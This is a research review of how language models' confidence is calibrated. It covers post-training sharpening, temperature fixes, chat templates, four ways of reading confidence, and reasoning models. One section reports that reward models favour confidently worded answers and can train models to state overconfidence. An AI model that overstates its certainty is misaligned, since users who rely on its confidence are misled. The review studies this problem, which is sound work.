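The ECE of 0.074 makes this kind of overconfidence look milder than it is, because OpenAI counted each of the four options as a separate prediction. A model that answers 86% of questions correctly, GPT-4's score on MMLU, and always gives its choice a probability of 1 would be overconfident by 14 percentage points on its chosen answers. Each rejected option would get a probability of 0 but be right about 5% of the time, so the average error over all four options would be only 0.07. If GPT-4's accuracy on the tested part of MMLU was similar, the post-trained model must have been almost certain of its answers to most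 questions.

The shape of the plot is also consistent with sharpening. Points for confidence between 10% and 40% stay much closer to the diagonal than points between 60% and 90%. With four options, sharpening has little effect near 25%, because it leaves four equal probabilities unchanged. But if one option has 0.40 and the others 0.20 each, raising the probabilities to the power of 2.5 and rescaling raises the 0.40 to 0.65.

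The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because GPT-4's post-training also included supervised examples and extra rewards from automatic classifiers. The two plots show the model only before and after all of this training.

### Repairing the probabilities with a temperature

If post-training acts like a lower temperature, a higher temperature should undo that effect. Before the GPT-4 report, Kadavath and colleagues had tried this in a short experiment on versions of their own base models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem.

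In the two-option example, a probability of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 raises the odds to the power of $1/2.5 = 0.4$:

$$32^{0.4} = 4, \qquad \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.80$$

The adjustment recovers the 0.80 that the base model started with.

The same temperature corrected the probabilities on three evaluations. It could not have done so if RLHF had distorted them upwards on some subjects and downwards on others. Kadavath and colleagues also point to an earlier result on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

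They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The simple argument assumes that the reward model knows no more than the original model and that people care only about correctness, so this could happen when those assumptions fail. If people also prefer longer or more familiar answers, for example, the reward shifts probability between answers for reasons unrelated to truth, and flattening the distribution does not undo that shift.

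The temperature adjustment corrects only the probabilities that a researcher reads at the point where the model gives its answer. Running a chatbot at a temperature of 2.5 would mostly produce erratic text.

### Separating the training from the chat format

Post-trained models usually receive their input in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Comparisons between a base model and a chat model therefore often vary both post-training and prompt format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by testing six pairs of models on MMLU. They gave each base model a plain prompt, then tested its post-trained version with both the same plain prompt and the question in its chat template.

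Chat models often begin with words such as "Certainly" or "Sure", so the probability of "B" as the first token is a poor guide to the answer. The researchers avoided this problem by starting the assistant's response with "Answer:", as in the plain prompt.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template | Share of wrong answers, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
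| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

Training raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Both increased it for all six models, but training added only 2.2 points for the larger Llama and 32.2 for the smaller Gemma, while the template added between 0.2 and 4.9. Training also raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but the Brier score, which depends on both accuracy and calibration, still got worse for every model.

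Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they calculated their Brier scores over all four options, as in the GPT-4 plots, but some of their values are too high for that. With its chat template, the smaller Gemma was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. A model with that accuracy could not score above 0.36 over four options, but it would score 0.419 over its chosen answers alone if it were always certain. The figures therefore probably describe only the chosen answers and shouldn't be compared directly with GPT-4's 0.074.

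The table shows how close each model is to total certainty. A model that always gives its choice a probability of 1 is overconfident by exactly its share of wrong answers, so the last column is roughly the upper limit on overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues draw the same limit in their plots of calibration error against accuracy. With the chat template, both Gemma models are almost at the limit, the Qwen3 models are at 80 to 90% of it, and both Llama models are at only about half.

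Within each family, the smaller model was worse calibrated mainly because it was wrong more often. How certain the models were depended little on their size but heavily on which company trained them, and presumably on its post-training methods, though six pairs from three companies are not enough to show which methods mattered. The researchers found the same ranking of base and post-trained models when they asked for confidence in other ways.

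### Which stage of training does the harm

The six post-trained models had each been through several stages of training, so we can't tell from these results which stage caused the change. Theory suggests that the stages with rewards did. Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, as base-model training does, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to keep calibration largely intact. They don't expect the same of reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Under their theory, nothing in these methods protects calibration, though the methods don't necessarily harm it.

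They checked this on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They again measured sampling agreement, which sharpening should affect much as it affects the probability of an answer letter. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

This is the cleanest comparison of training stages because each version builds on the one before. But it covers one model at one size, and DPO is only one way to train on preferences.

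Other researchers blame an earlier stage. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu and colleagues followed models through their training. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the study found that instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses) and the use of synthetic data are primary drivers of miscalibration.

Log loss rewards a model for matching the text it is trained on, which helps reconcile the two results. If that text came from a model that had already learned to answer A every time in the 80:20 case, a student that minimizes log loss by copying it perfectly will also give A a probability near 1. The student will be calibrated to its teacher but overconfident about the truth. Small datasets add the risk that the model memorizes its training examples, as with the fine-tuned classifiers that Chen and colleagues studied.

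Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised version of Mistral also learned from dialogues written by a chat model and stayed fairly well calibrated. Those dialogues may have contained too few short factual answers for it to learn excessive certainty, but nobody has tested this.

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He et al., 2023) suggests a different explanation. A model answering a multiple-choice question is uncertain both about which option is right and about how to phrase the reply. A base model might write "B", repeat the text of the option, or begin a sentence. Post-training teaches a preferred format, and the model becomes much more certain about the format. The paper concludes that models become overconfident partly because the two uncertainties get mixed up, so that certainty about the format carries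 over to the choice of option. If so, even training that teaches no facts and rewards no guesses could raise the answer probabilities.

The evidence suggests that preference training harms calibration in the Mistral family. Supervised training can also harm calibration, depending on the data, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule about which stage is worse.

### Rewards for confident wording

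Sharpening changes how a model spreads its probability over possible answers. RLHF can also make a model *write* more confidently, for a different reason. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reward models give higher scores to responses that claim more confidence.

A reward model called ArmoRM usually preferred responses with high confidence scores, whether the responses were good or bad. The experiment used nearly 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which one response in each pair is better than the other. It added a confidence score to each response, either a random number from 7 to 10 or one from 0 to 3. When both versions contained the same good response, ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence version 2,884 times and the low-confidence version 89 times. When both contained the same bad response,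 the counts were 2,598 and 374.

The bias was strong enough to outweigh quality. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM rated the worse response higher in 231 pairs, about 8%. When the worse response carried high confidence and the better one low confidence, it rated the worse response higher in 1,754 pairs, or 59%. A DPO model, which can also serve as a reward model, was less biased and rated the high-confidence version of the same response higher only about 60% of the time.

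Leng and colleagues' results are weaker evidence than they suggest that this bias makes trained models more overconfident. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, and compared them with the supervised models they had started from. The ECE of the stated confidence rose in only 11 of their 24 comparisons and fell in the other 13, although they write that PPO worsened calibration.

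Accuracy accounts for much of this. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence can be estimated by adding the two reported figures, ECE and accuracy. By this estimate, average stated confidence rose in all 24 comparisons, but only by about one percentage point on average, and accuracy often rose by more. Confidence had little room to rise further because the supervised models already averaged between 86% and nearly 100%.

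The bias also had little chance to affect ordinary PPO training, because the training prompts didn't ask for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues ran another version with the same reward model, in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one. For Llama, this version gave a higher ECE than ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the ECE rose from 0.173 to 0.222 when the model answered directly, even though accuracy rose by a point. For Mistral, the ECE rose in only half of the comparisons.

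They then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. After training with this reward model, Llama's ECE on the same CommonsenseQA test fell to 0.121. Since the prompts were the same and only the reward model had changed, this is good evidence that a biased reward can produce overconfident statements, at least in Llama.

Post-training can sharpen a model's answer probabilities without making its wording more confident, and vice versa. A sharpened model could give the letter A a probability of 0.97 and still write "I am about 80% sure", while another model could split its letter probabilities 80:20 and write that it is certain. Developers could remove the bias towards confident wording from their reward model and still sharpen the answer probabilities, because rewarding correct answers is enough to do that.

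### Does RLHF destroy calibration?

Sharpening raises the probabilities of a model's favourite answers but keeps them in order. With two options and the same power of 2.5 as before, favourites at 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.73, 0.97 and 0.999. None of the new numbers is a good estimate of accuracy, but the answer most likely to be wrong still has the lowest one. The common summary that RLHF "destroys" calibration is therefore mostly wrong if it means that the model's uncertainty is gone.

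Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities of the chosen options were consistently miscalibrated. In models that did well, though, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. The more accurate a model was, the better its probabilities predicted which answers were correct, but calibration error showed no such link with accuracy.

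A user can benefit from this ordering even if the probabilities are inaccurate. Plaut and colleagues used a small set of questions with known answers to choose a cutoff, then let the models abstain whenever the probability fell below it, which improved their performance. In the example above, a cutoff of 0.9 would reject the favourite at 0.73 and keep the other two. A user who read 0.97 as the chance of a correct answer would expect 3 errors in 100 answers but would get 20.

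It is also wrong to blame only RLHF. DPO harmed calibration in Mistral, and supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data seems able to do so as well. The damage also varies between models. The larger Llama lost 2.2 points to training and still had an ECE of only 0.109 in its chat template, whereas the smaller Gemma was almost always certain but got two in five questions wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues even found that some post-trained models were underconfident on grade-school mathematics when they used a chain of thought.

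Post-training usually makes answer probabilities overconfident, by an amount that varies greatly between models, but much of the information in them remains usable. The evidence for this is strong. It comes from GPT-4, six pairs of open models, 15 chat models and many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, and the studies used two different measures of confidence.

Because the base model's probabilities are often better calibrated than the chat model's, some researchers use them instead. *BaseCal* (2026) takes the answer from the chat model and uses the base model to estimate confidence in it. In the opening example, the chat model would answer A, and the system would report the base model's 0.80 instead of the chat model's 0.97. Unlike fitting a temperature, this method doesn't require questions with known answers.

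Borrowing the base model's confidence requires access to that model, which the companies behind many leading chatbots don't release. It also works less well when the two models give different answers. If post-training has changed the answer from A to B, the base model may give B a probability of only 0.2, which is too low if there are good grounds for the change. Such cases are not rare, as post-training raised the smaller Gemma's accuracy on MMLU from 49% to 57%, which required changing some of its answers. Luo and colleagues (2025), who also use a base model to recalibrate its post-trained version, designed their method to account for these disagreements.

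## Four ways of reading a model's confidence

Suppose a chat model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra". A researcher can quantify its confidence in that answer in four ways. Each needs its own prompt and a certain kind of access to the model, and each measures something slightly different.

### One question, four readings

To get the answer probability, the researcher gives the model the question and records the probability of "Canberra" at the point where the answer starts. This takes only one run, but the researcher needs access to the model's probabilities. The number measures how likely the model is to write that exact text at that point. A model that always gets the capital right will still give "Canberra" a low probability there if it usually begins with "The capital of Australia is".

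P(True) uses a second prompt to ask the model whether the proposed answer is true. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes two versions. One reads the probability of "True" directly. The other repeats the prompt many times and counts how often the reply is "True", which takes more queries but also works when the model's probabilities aren't available. Both versions measure the model's judgement of an existing answer, so other ways of wording the reply no longer take probability away from "Canberra".

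Sampling agreement works on any model that gives varied answers, but it takes perhaps ten runs and needs a way to recognize that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer. It measures how concentrated the model's answers are, so if the model had learned the common misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital, all ten samples could agree on Sydney.

Stated confidence is the easiest of the four to collect. The prompt asks for a best guess and the probability that it is right, and any chat model can write both in one run. But the model produces a probability such as "0.9" the same way it produces an answer such as "Canberra", by predicting tokens, so the number is informative only if training has linked such numbers to the model's chances of being right.

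Researchers' access to a model often determines which method they use. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence in medical consultations. Eleven need only the model's written text, while the other 16 need its probabilities or other internal data.

### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in GPT-3. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-3 got 52.3% of the GSM8K word problems right, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.475. That is very close to its error rate of 47.7%, so its stated confidence must have been near 100% on almost every problem.

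They also multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in each response, including the reasoning. The ECE was 0.523, the same as the accuracy, which means that this confidence was close to zero throughout. Any particular sequence of reasoning is very improbable, even if its conclusion is right. So on the same problems, the model was overconfident by 47 points when measured by its stated confidence and underconfident by 52 points when measured by its token probabilities.

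Few researchers would use the probability of a whole page to estimate accuracy, but more sensible readings can differ almost as much. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B on MMLU and found an ECE of 0.04 with P(True) and 0.52 with stated percentages. The good calibration of base models therefore doesn't extend to the percentages they state.

The readings can differ because of how models are trained. A "90%" in the training text usually expresses how sure the writer was, so learning to predict it doesn't teach a model how often its own answers are right. Post-training can then concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers without a matching change in the percentages it writes.

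### Stated confidence against ten samples

In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that stated confidence was usually the better calibrated of the two. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 school science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The models answered in free text, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

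The best-known result is for GPT-4 on TriviaQA, where stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for what the paper calls the model's "conditional probabilities". Stated confidence had a smaller advantage on SciQ (0.201 versus 0.219). On TruthfulQA it was also better (0.350 versus 0.445), but still poorly calibrated.

Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities by asking each question ten times and taking the share of the most common answer, because many of the companies didn't provide probabilities from the models' output layers. In this report's terms, they found that stated confidence was better calibrated than sampling agreement, which is different from the claim many readers take from the paper.

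Ten samples give a rough estimate that tends to be too high. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average. This was probably a minor problem, since using 20 samples for GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve its calibration. The estimates for the two Claude models were further distorted because their default setting samples only from the most probable tokens, just enough of them to reach a total probability of 70%. If "Canberra" is a single token with a probability of 0.75, all ten samples will be "Canberra", and the measured confidence will be 1.

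The two methods were also evaluated on different answers. Sampling agreement used the most common of the ten answers, while stated confidence used the guess in a single response. Some of the difference in ECE could therefore reflect a difference in accuracy.

### Changing only the prompt

The same experiments show how much stated confidence depends on the request. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on SciQ, with the two other readings for comparison:

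| What the researchers asked for | ECE |
|---|---|
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.065 |
| Two guesses, each with a probability | 0.132 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.234 |
| *Sampling agreement* | 0.256 |
| *P(True), estimated from samples* | 0.312 |
| A chain of thought and one guess, then a probability in a second message | 0.323 |
| One guess, then a probability in a second message | 0.340 |

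Stated confidence is both the best and the worst reading in this table, depending on the prompt. If Tian and colleagues had tried only the prompts that ask for a single guess first and its probability afterwards, they would have reported that sampling agreement was better calibrated on these questions. Chain of thought does not seem to have caused the worse calibration, because the prompt that asks for the probability in a second message without chain of thought did slightly worse.

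Asking for several guesses probably helps by making the model divide its confidence among them. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a request for one number lets a model focus on the answer it already rates most likely. If it also has to assign probabilities to Sydney and Melbourne, less is left for Canberra. This corrects overconfidence, but it can make a model underconfident if its confidence was already about right. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.024 with one guess to 0.041 with four.

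Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, went further and asked models for a probability for every possible label. On sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the ECE was 0.037 for Claude 2, 0.052 for Claude 3 and 0.034 for Mixtral, an open model. Claude 3 was underconfident, since the temperature that best corrected its probabilities was 0.64, which pushes them closer to 0 or 1. Claude 2 and Mixtral were overconfident and needed the opposite correction.

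### Eighty to a hundred, in steps of five

Xiong and colleagues worked at about the same time and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B (a chat model built on an earlier Llama) on eight sets of questions, covering sports, general reasoning, two kinds of arithmetic problem, dates, counting objects, law and business ethics. Their basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence level.

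Most of the stated values fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether the answers were right or wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. The average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. The values also distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers, with an average AUROC between 0.51 and 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

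Some of the prompts lowered the ECE a great deal, but for different reasons. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 originally answered 28% of the problems correctly with an ECE of 0.66. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose to 80% and its ECE fell to 0.10, because its accuracy now nearly matched its high confidence. A prompt asking for several guesses, borrowed from Tian and colleagues, cut the ECE to 0.20 even though accuracy fell to 23%, so the model's confidence must have fallen too.

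Better reasoning did not make the stated confidence more informative. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the GSM8K problems right and stated 100% confidence on every problem. That gives a respectable ECE of 0.064 but no indication of which answers are wrong. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made almost no difference, with ECEs of 0.274 and 0.281.

Repeated sampling helped to pick out errors. When GPT-3.5 reasoned through each GSM8K problem five times, the agreement among its answers had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 for a single stated confidence. Across five sets of questions, the average AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.730 and the average ECE fell from 0.250 to 0.187.

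### Why the headlines point in opposite directions

The two studies report similar results for GPT-4. Its ECE averages 0.19 over Tian and colleagues' three sets, with the prompt for one guess, and 0.18 over Xiong and colleagues' eight sets. The comparison is rough, because Tian and colleagues' definition of ECE leaves it unclear whether they squared the gaps. One team described such numbers as better than an alternative and the other described them as too high, which can both be true.

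The weaker models did worse in Xiong and colleagues' study than in Tian and colleagues'. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.38 compared with 0.23, and Llama 2 averaged 0.44 compared with 0.22. The questions probably account for much of the gap. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall, while Xiong and colleagues included arithmetic and puzzles that the models had to answer without writing out any working.

A model that always says 90% has an ECE of 0.10 on questions it gets right 80% of the time and 0.60 on questions it gets right 30% of the time, even though it states its confidence the same way on both. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use the same reasoning to show that accuracy distorts comparisons between models. In 40 comparisons on their own data, the more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE, and its advantage in ECE grew with the gap in accuracy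 (a correlation of −0.67).

Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better than sampling agreement, and Xiong and colleagues found the reverse. The prompt explains much of this remaining conflict. In Xiong and colleagues' study, sampling had an average ECE of 0.187, which was better than the result for a single number stated after a chain of thought but worse than the 0.178 for the prompt that asked for several guesses on the same five sets. The two studies are therefore compatible on calibration.

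Sampling agreement was still better at discrimination, at 0.730 against 0.652, and its largest gains came in arithmetic. That makes sense if slips in a long calculation lead to many different wrong answers, while a false belief about a trivia question leads to the same wrong answer every time. I expect sampling to be less useful on a set like TruthfulQA, which is consistent with the ECE of 0.445 that Tian and colleagues report for GPT-4's sampling agreement there.

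### Asking about the wrong answers too

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how confident they were in answers they hadn't given, which neither of the other studies did. For each MMLU question, they put one of the four options into the conversation as if the model had chosen it, asked how likely it was to be correct, and then repeated this with the other three. They measured confidence using a percentage from 0 to 100, a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and P(True).

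They also tried showing the option in the user's message instead, and asking about "the answer" rather than "your answer". The table gives the average ECE over their six pairs of open models.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Chat models, option shown as the model's own answer | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Chat models, option shown in the user's message | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

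Stated confidence did much worse than P(True), the opposite of what Tian and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5. But three quarters of the answers in this test are wrong by design, so a calibrated model should give the options an average confidence of 25%. A model that gave every option 85% would have an ECE of 0.60. When an option appeared as the model's own answer, the confidences for a question's four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how confidence was read, instead of 100%.

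A model can fail this test and still state a reasonable confidence in the answers it would choose. The test mainly shows whether the model will reject a bad answer, which is useful to know if it will be checking other people's work. The test may also favour P(True), because many wrong exam options are easier to reject than a model's own plausible mistakes, which Kadavath and colleagues found hard for models to judge.

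To get a percentage from the model, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared its probability for each number from 0 to 100 with and without the question, and took the number whose probability the question raised most. This removes a general preference for certain numbers, but the result may not be the number the model would have written for a user. P(True) also did not do best for every model. For the smaller Gemma 3 chat model, its ECE was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for phrases.

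The comparison between the last two rows of the table is cleaner because both use the same options. Presenting an option as the model's own answer raised the model's average confidence in it by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. The increase was about the same for right and wrong options. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias and suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it, as a simple remedy.

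The remedy improves calibration by lowering confidence that was too high. This doesn't necessarily mean the model has become a better judge. Even with the options in the user's message, the four confidences added up to well over 100%.

### First answers and criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar tendency to stick with earlier answers, but measured confidence differently. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B and used its answer probabilities, flattened with a temperature of 3.3 to make them better calibrated. Each question offered two options for a city's latitude, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak.

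After the model had answered, a second message gave it a chance to change its answer. The message contained advice from a made-up LLM, along with that LLM's supposed accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The researchers left the first answer visible to the model in half of the cases and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

When the advice was blank and the first answer hidden, the model's confidence in that answer stayed almost exactly at the correct level. When the answer was visible, confidence was 0.21 too high, although the blank advice gave the model no new information. Across all cases, the model also changed its answer less often when the first answer was visible (13%) than when it was hidden (33%). This difference disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer had come from another LLM.

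Contradiction had a large effect in the other direction. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.8 and hears that an LLM with 70% accuracy chose the other option. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

With the first answer hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence by an average of 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, confidence would fall to 0.37 and the model would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the model changed its confidence by only about 10% more than it should have. Even when advisers were described as right 50% of the time, no better than chance, the model usually adopted their answer unless its initial confidence was above 0.77.

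After contradiction, the model's confidence was 0.30 too low when its first answer was hidden, but 0.09 too high when the answer was visible, as it would be in an ordinary chat. The results therefore don't show a general collapse in confidence under criticism. When the answer was visible, contradiction still had about twice the proper effect, but seeing the answer raised the model's confidence by more than enough to offset the excess. The model switched answers 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible.

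Kumaran and colleagues also use "overconfidence" in a different sense from the calibration studies. They compare the model's final confidence with what Bayes' rule would give, starting from its initial confidence, whereas calibration studies compare confidence with the share of answers that are right. Kumaran and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues both find that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. One team used answer probabilities and the other used P(True) and written statements, so this finding is unlikely to be a quirk of how models talk about confidence.

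### Turning phrases into numbers

If a model says that its answer is "likely" to be right, researchers have to decide what number "likely" stands for. Tian and colleagues did this in two ways. First, they used values from a survey in which 123 people on social media said what such phrases meant to them. Second, they calculated how often the model's answers were right when it used each phrase, and used that share as the phrase's value for new questions from the same set.

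GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the fitted ones. On TruthfulQA it fell from 0.241 to 0.082, and on TriviaQA it barely changed. Both calculations used the same phrases from the model and differed only in the probability assigned to each phrase.

The two dictionaries can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose people take "almost certain" to mean 95%, but a model that uses the phrase is right 70% of the time. The survey values will show that the phrase misleads readers by 25 points. But the fitted value will be about 70%, so with it the phrase will count as well calibrated. The fitted value is useful to software that can look it up, but not to a person reading the answer.

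Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their seven phrases evenly, from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". On this scale, a model whose "very high" answers are right 90% of the time is overconfident by 10 points, although most people would probably say it had used the phrase correctly. Some of the high ECE for phrases may come from this scale.

Most users never ask a model how confident it is, so they have to go by the tone of its answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, had GPT-4 rate how confident other models' answers sounded, and corrected by hand any ratings they disagreed with. The tone was considerably worse calibrated than the numbers the models gave when asked. For four of the 11 models, answers that sounded moderately confident were right more often than those that sounded most confident.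 Apart from outright refusals, the models rarely hedged unless told to. A model's well-calibrated percentages may therefore be of little use to people who don't ask for them.

### Comparing readings on the same answers

A fair comparison between readings should apply them to the same answers. Tian and colleagues did not do this, but Kim and Kang (2026) did in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They used Tian and colleagues' prompt to ask five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a guess and a probability on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, making 20 combinations of model and question set. They then kept each answer fixed and calculated its probability after different preceding texts.

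After the bare question, the answers had an average probability of 0.149. After the prompt that had actually produced them, it was 0.732. So the answer probabilities were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the full prompt. (To allow for length, Kim and Kang used the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities.)

Most of the change came from the instructions rather than from asking about confidence, since telling the model to reply with a short guess had much of the same effect. Without this instruction, a chat model would often start with a full sentence, which probably explains part of the low probability of a bare "Canberra". This is the same confusion between format and content that He and colleagues described in multiple-choice questions. The models had also picked the most probable tokens under the full prompt, so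 their answers were bound to have a relatively high probability under that prompt.

The preceding text also affected which reading came out ahead:

| Reading | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Answer probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Answer probability after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the answer probability measured after the bare question, but worse than the one measured after the full prompt. The average ECE of the answer probabilities hardly differed between the bare question and the full prompt, although individual ECEs rose or fell a lot. In eight of the 20 combinations, changing the preceding text changed which reading had the lower ECE. Probabilities around 0.73 better match a model's accuracy on questions it usually gets right, while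 those around 0.15 better match its accuracy on questions it usually gets wrong.

In these models, stated confidence had the highest average ECE, contrary to Tian and colleagues' main finding. That finding came mostly from much larger commercial models, and even in 2023 the advantage of stated confidence was less consistent for Llama 2. Kim and Kang found that the preceding text also mattered in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they did not test closed models.

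They also tested what affects the stated numbers by replacing the model's guess with other answers and having it write only the probability. The model gave the correct answer just 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of the pairs it gave the correct answer less. On TriviaQA, which accepts several versions of an answer, replacing one correct version with a more common one raised confidence by 15 points. The numbers seem to depend partly on how familiar an answer looks. But they were not meaningless, since answers of entirely the wrong kind got only 18% on average.

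Earlier comparisons differ in which preceding text they use, and some don't report it. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 of them, which contained 15 measurements based on probabilities or repeated samples. Nine of these used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six used one that did, but in four cases Kim and Kang had to infer this from the method. They conclude that no preceding text is neutral and that researchers should measure confidence with the text that will be used in practice. For example, a system that accepts only answers with a probability above 0.5 might accept most answers under one prompt and reject nearly all of the same answers under another.

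## Reasoning models, and models trained to state their confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues report that "chain-of-thought reasoning breaks calibration". Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that models trained to reason at length are better calibrated than ordinary chat models. The two groups measured different kinds of confidence in different kinds of model, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

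### Confidence stated after slow thinking

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model got the same prompt, which told it to solve the question step by step, think through its confidence, and then pick one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). The chat models therefore wrote a chain of thought too. The reasoning models differed in using "slow thinking", which meant trying alternative answers, checking their work and backtracking.

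The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia and four of harder exam questions. The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC than its chat counterpart in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count may not be exact, because two of the reasoning models (QwQ, and Qwen3 in its thinking mode) have identical figures in the tables for every set, probably through a copying error. Without those two, the reasoning models still did better in 21 of 24 comparisons.

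Higher accuracy can't explain why the reasoning models were better calibrated on trivia. On TriviaQA, the Qwen2.5 chat model got 72% right with an ECE of 0.129, and R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on the same base, got 73% right with an ECE of 0.042. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with unambiguous answers, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its chat counterpart but still had a lower ECE, 0.209 against 0.246.

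To see when the improvement occurs, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length, and had the model answer and state its confidence at each point. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain went on. The chat models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

Another experiment removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked it for a new answer and confidence:

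| Reasoning shown to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the thoughts about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Calibration was about as poor when the reasoning went straight to the answer as when there was no reasoning. Thinking explicitly about confidence made little difference. Removing the phrases of doubt changed the model's level of confidence, but the model then separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.782 to 0.837), mostly by stating either 95% or 65% confidence.

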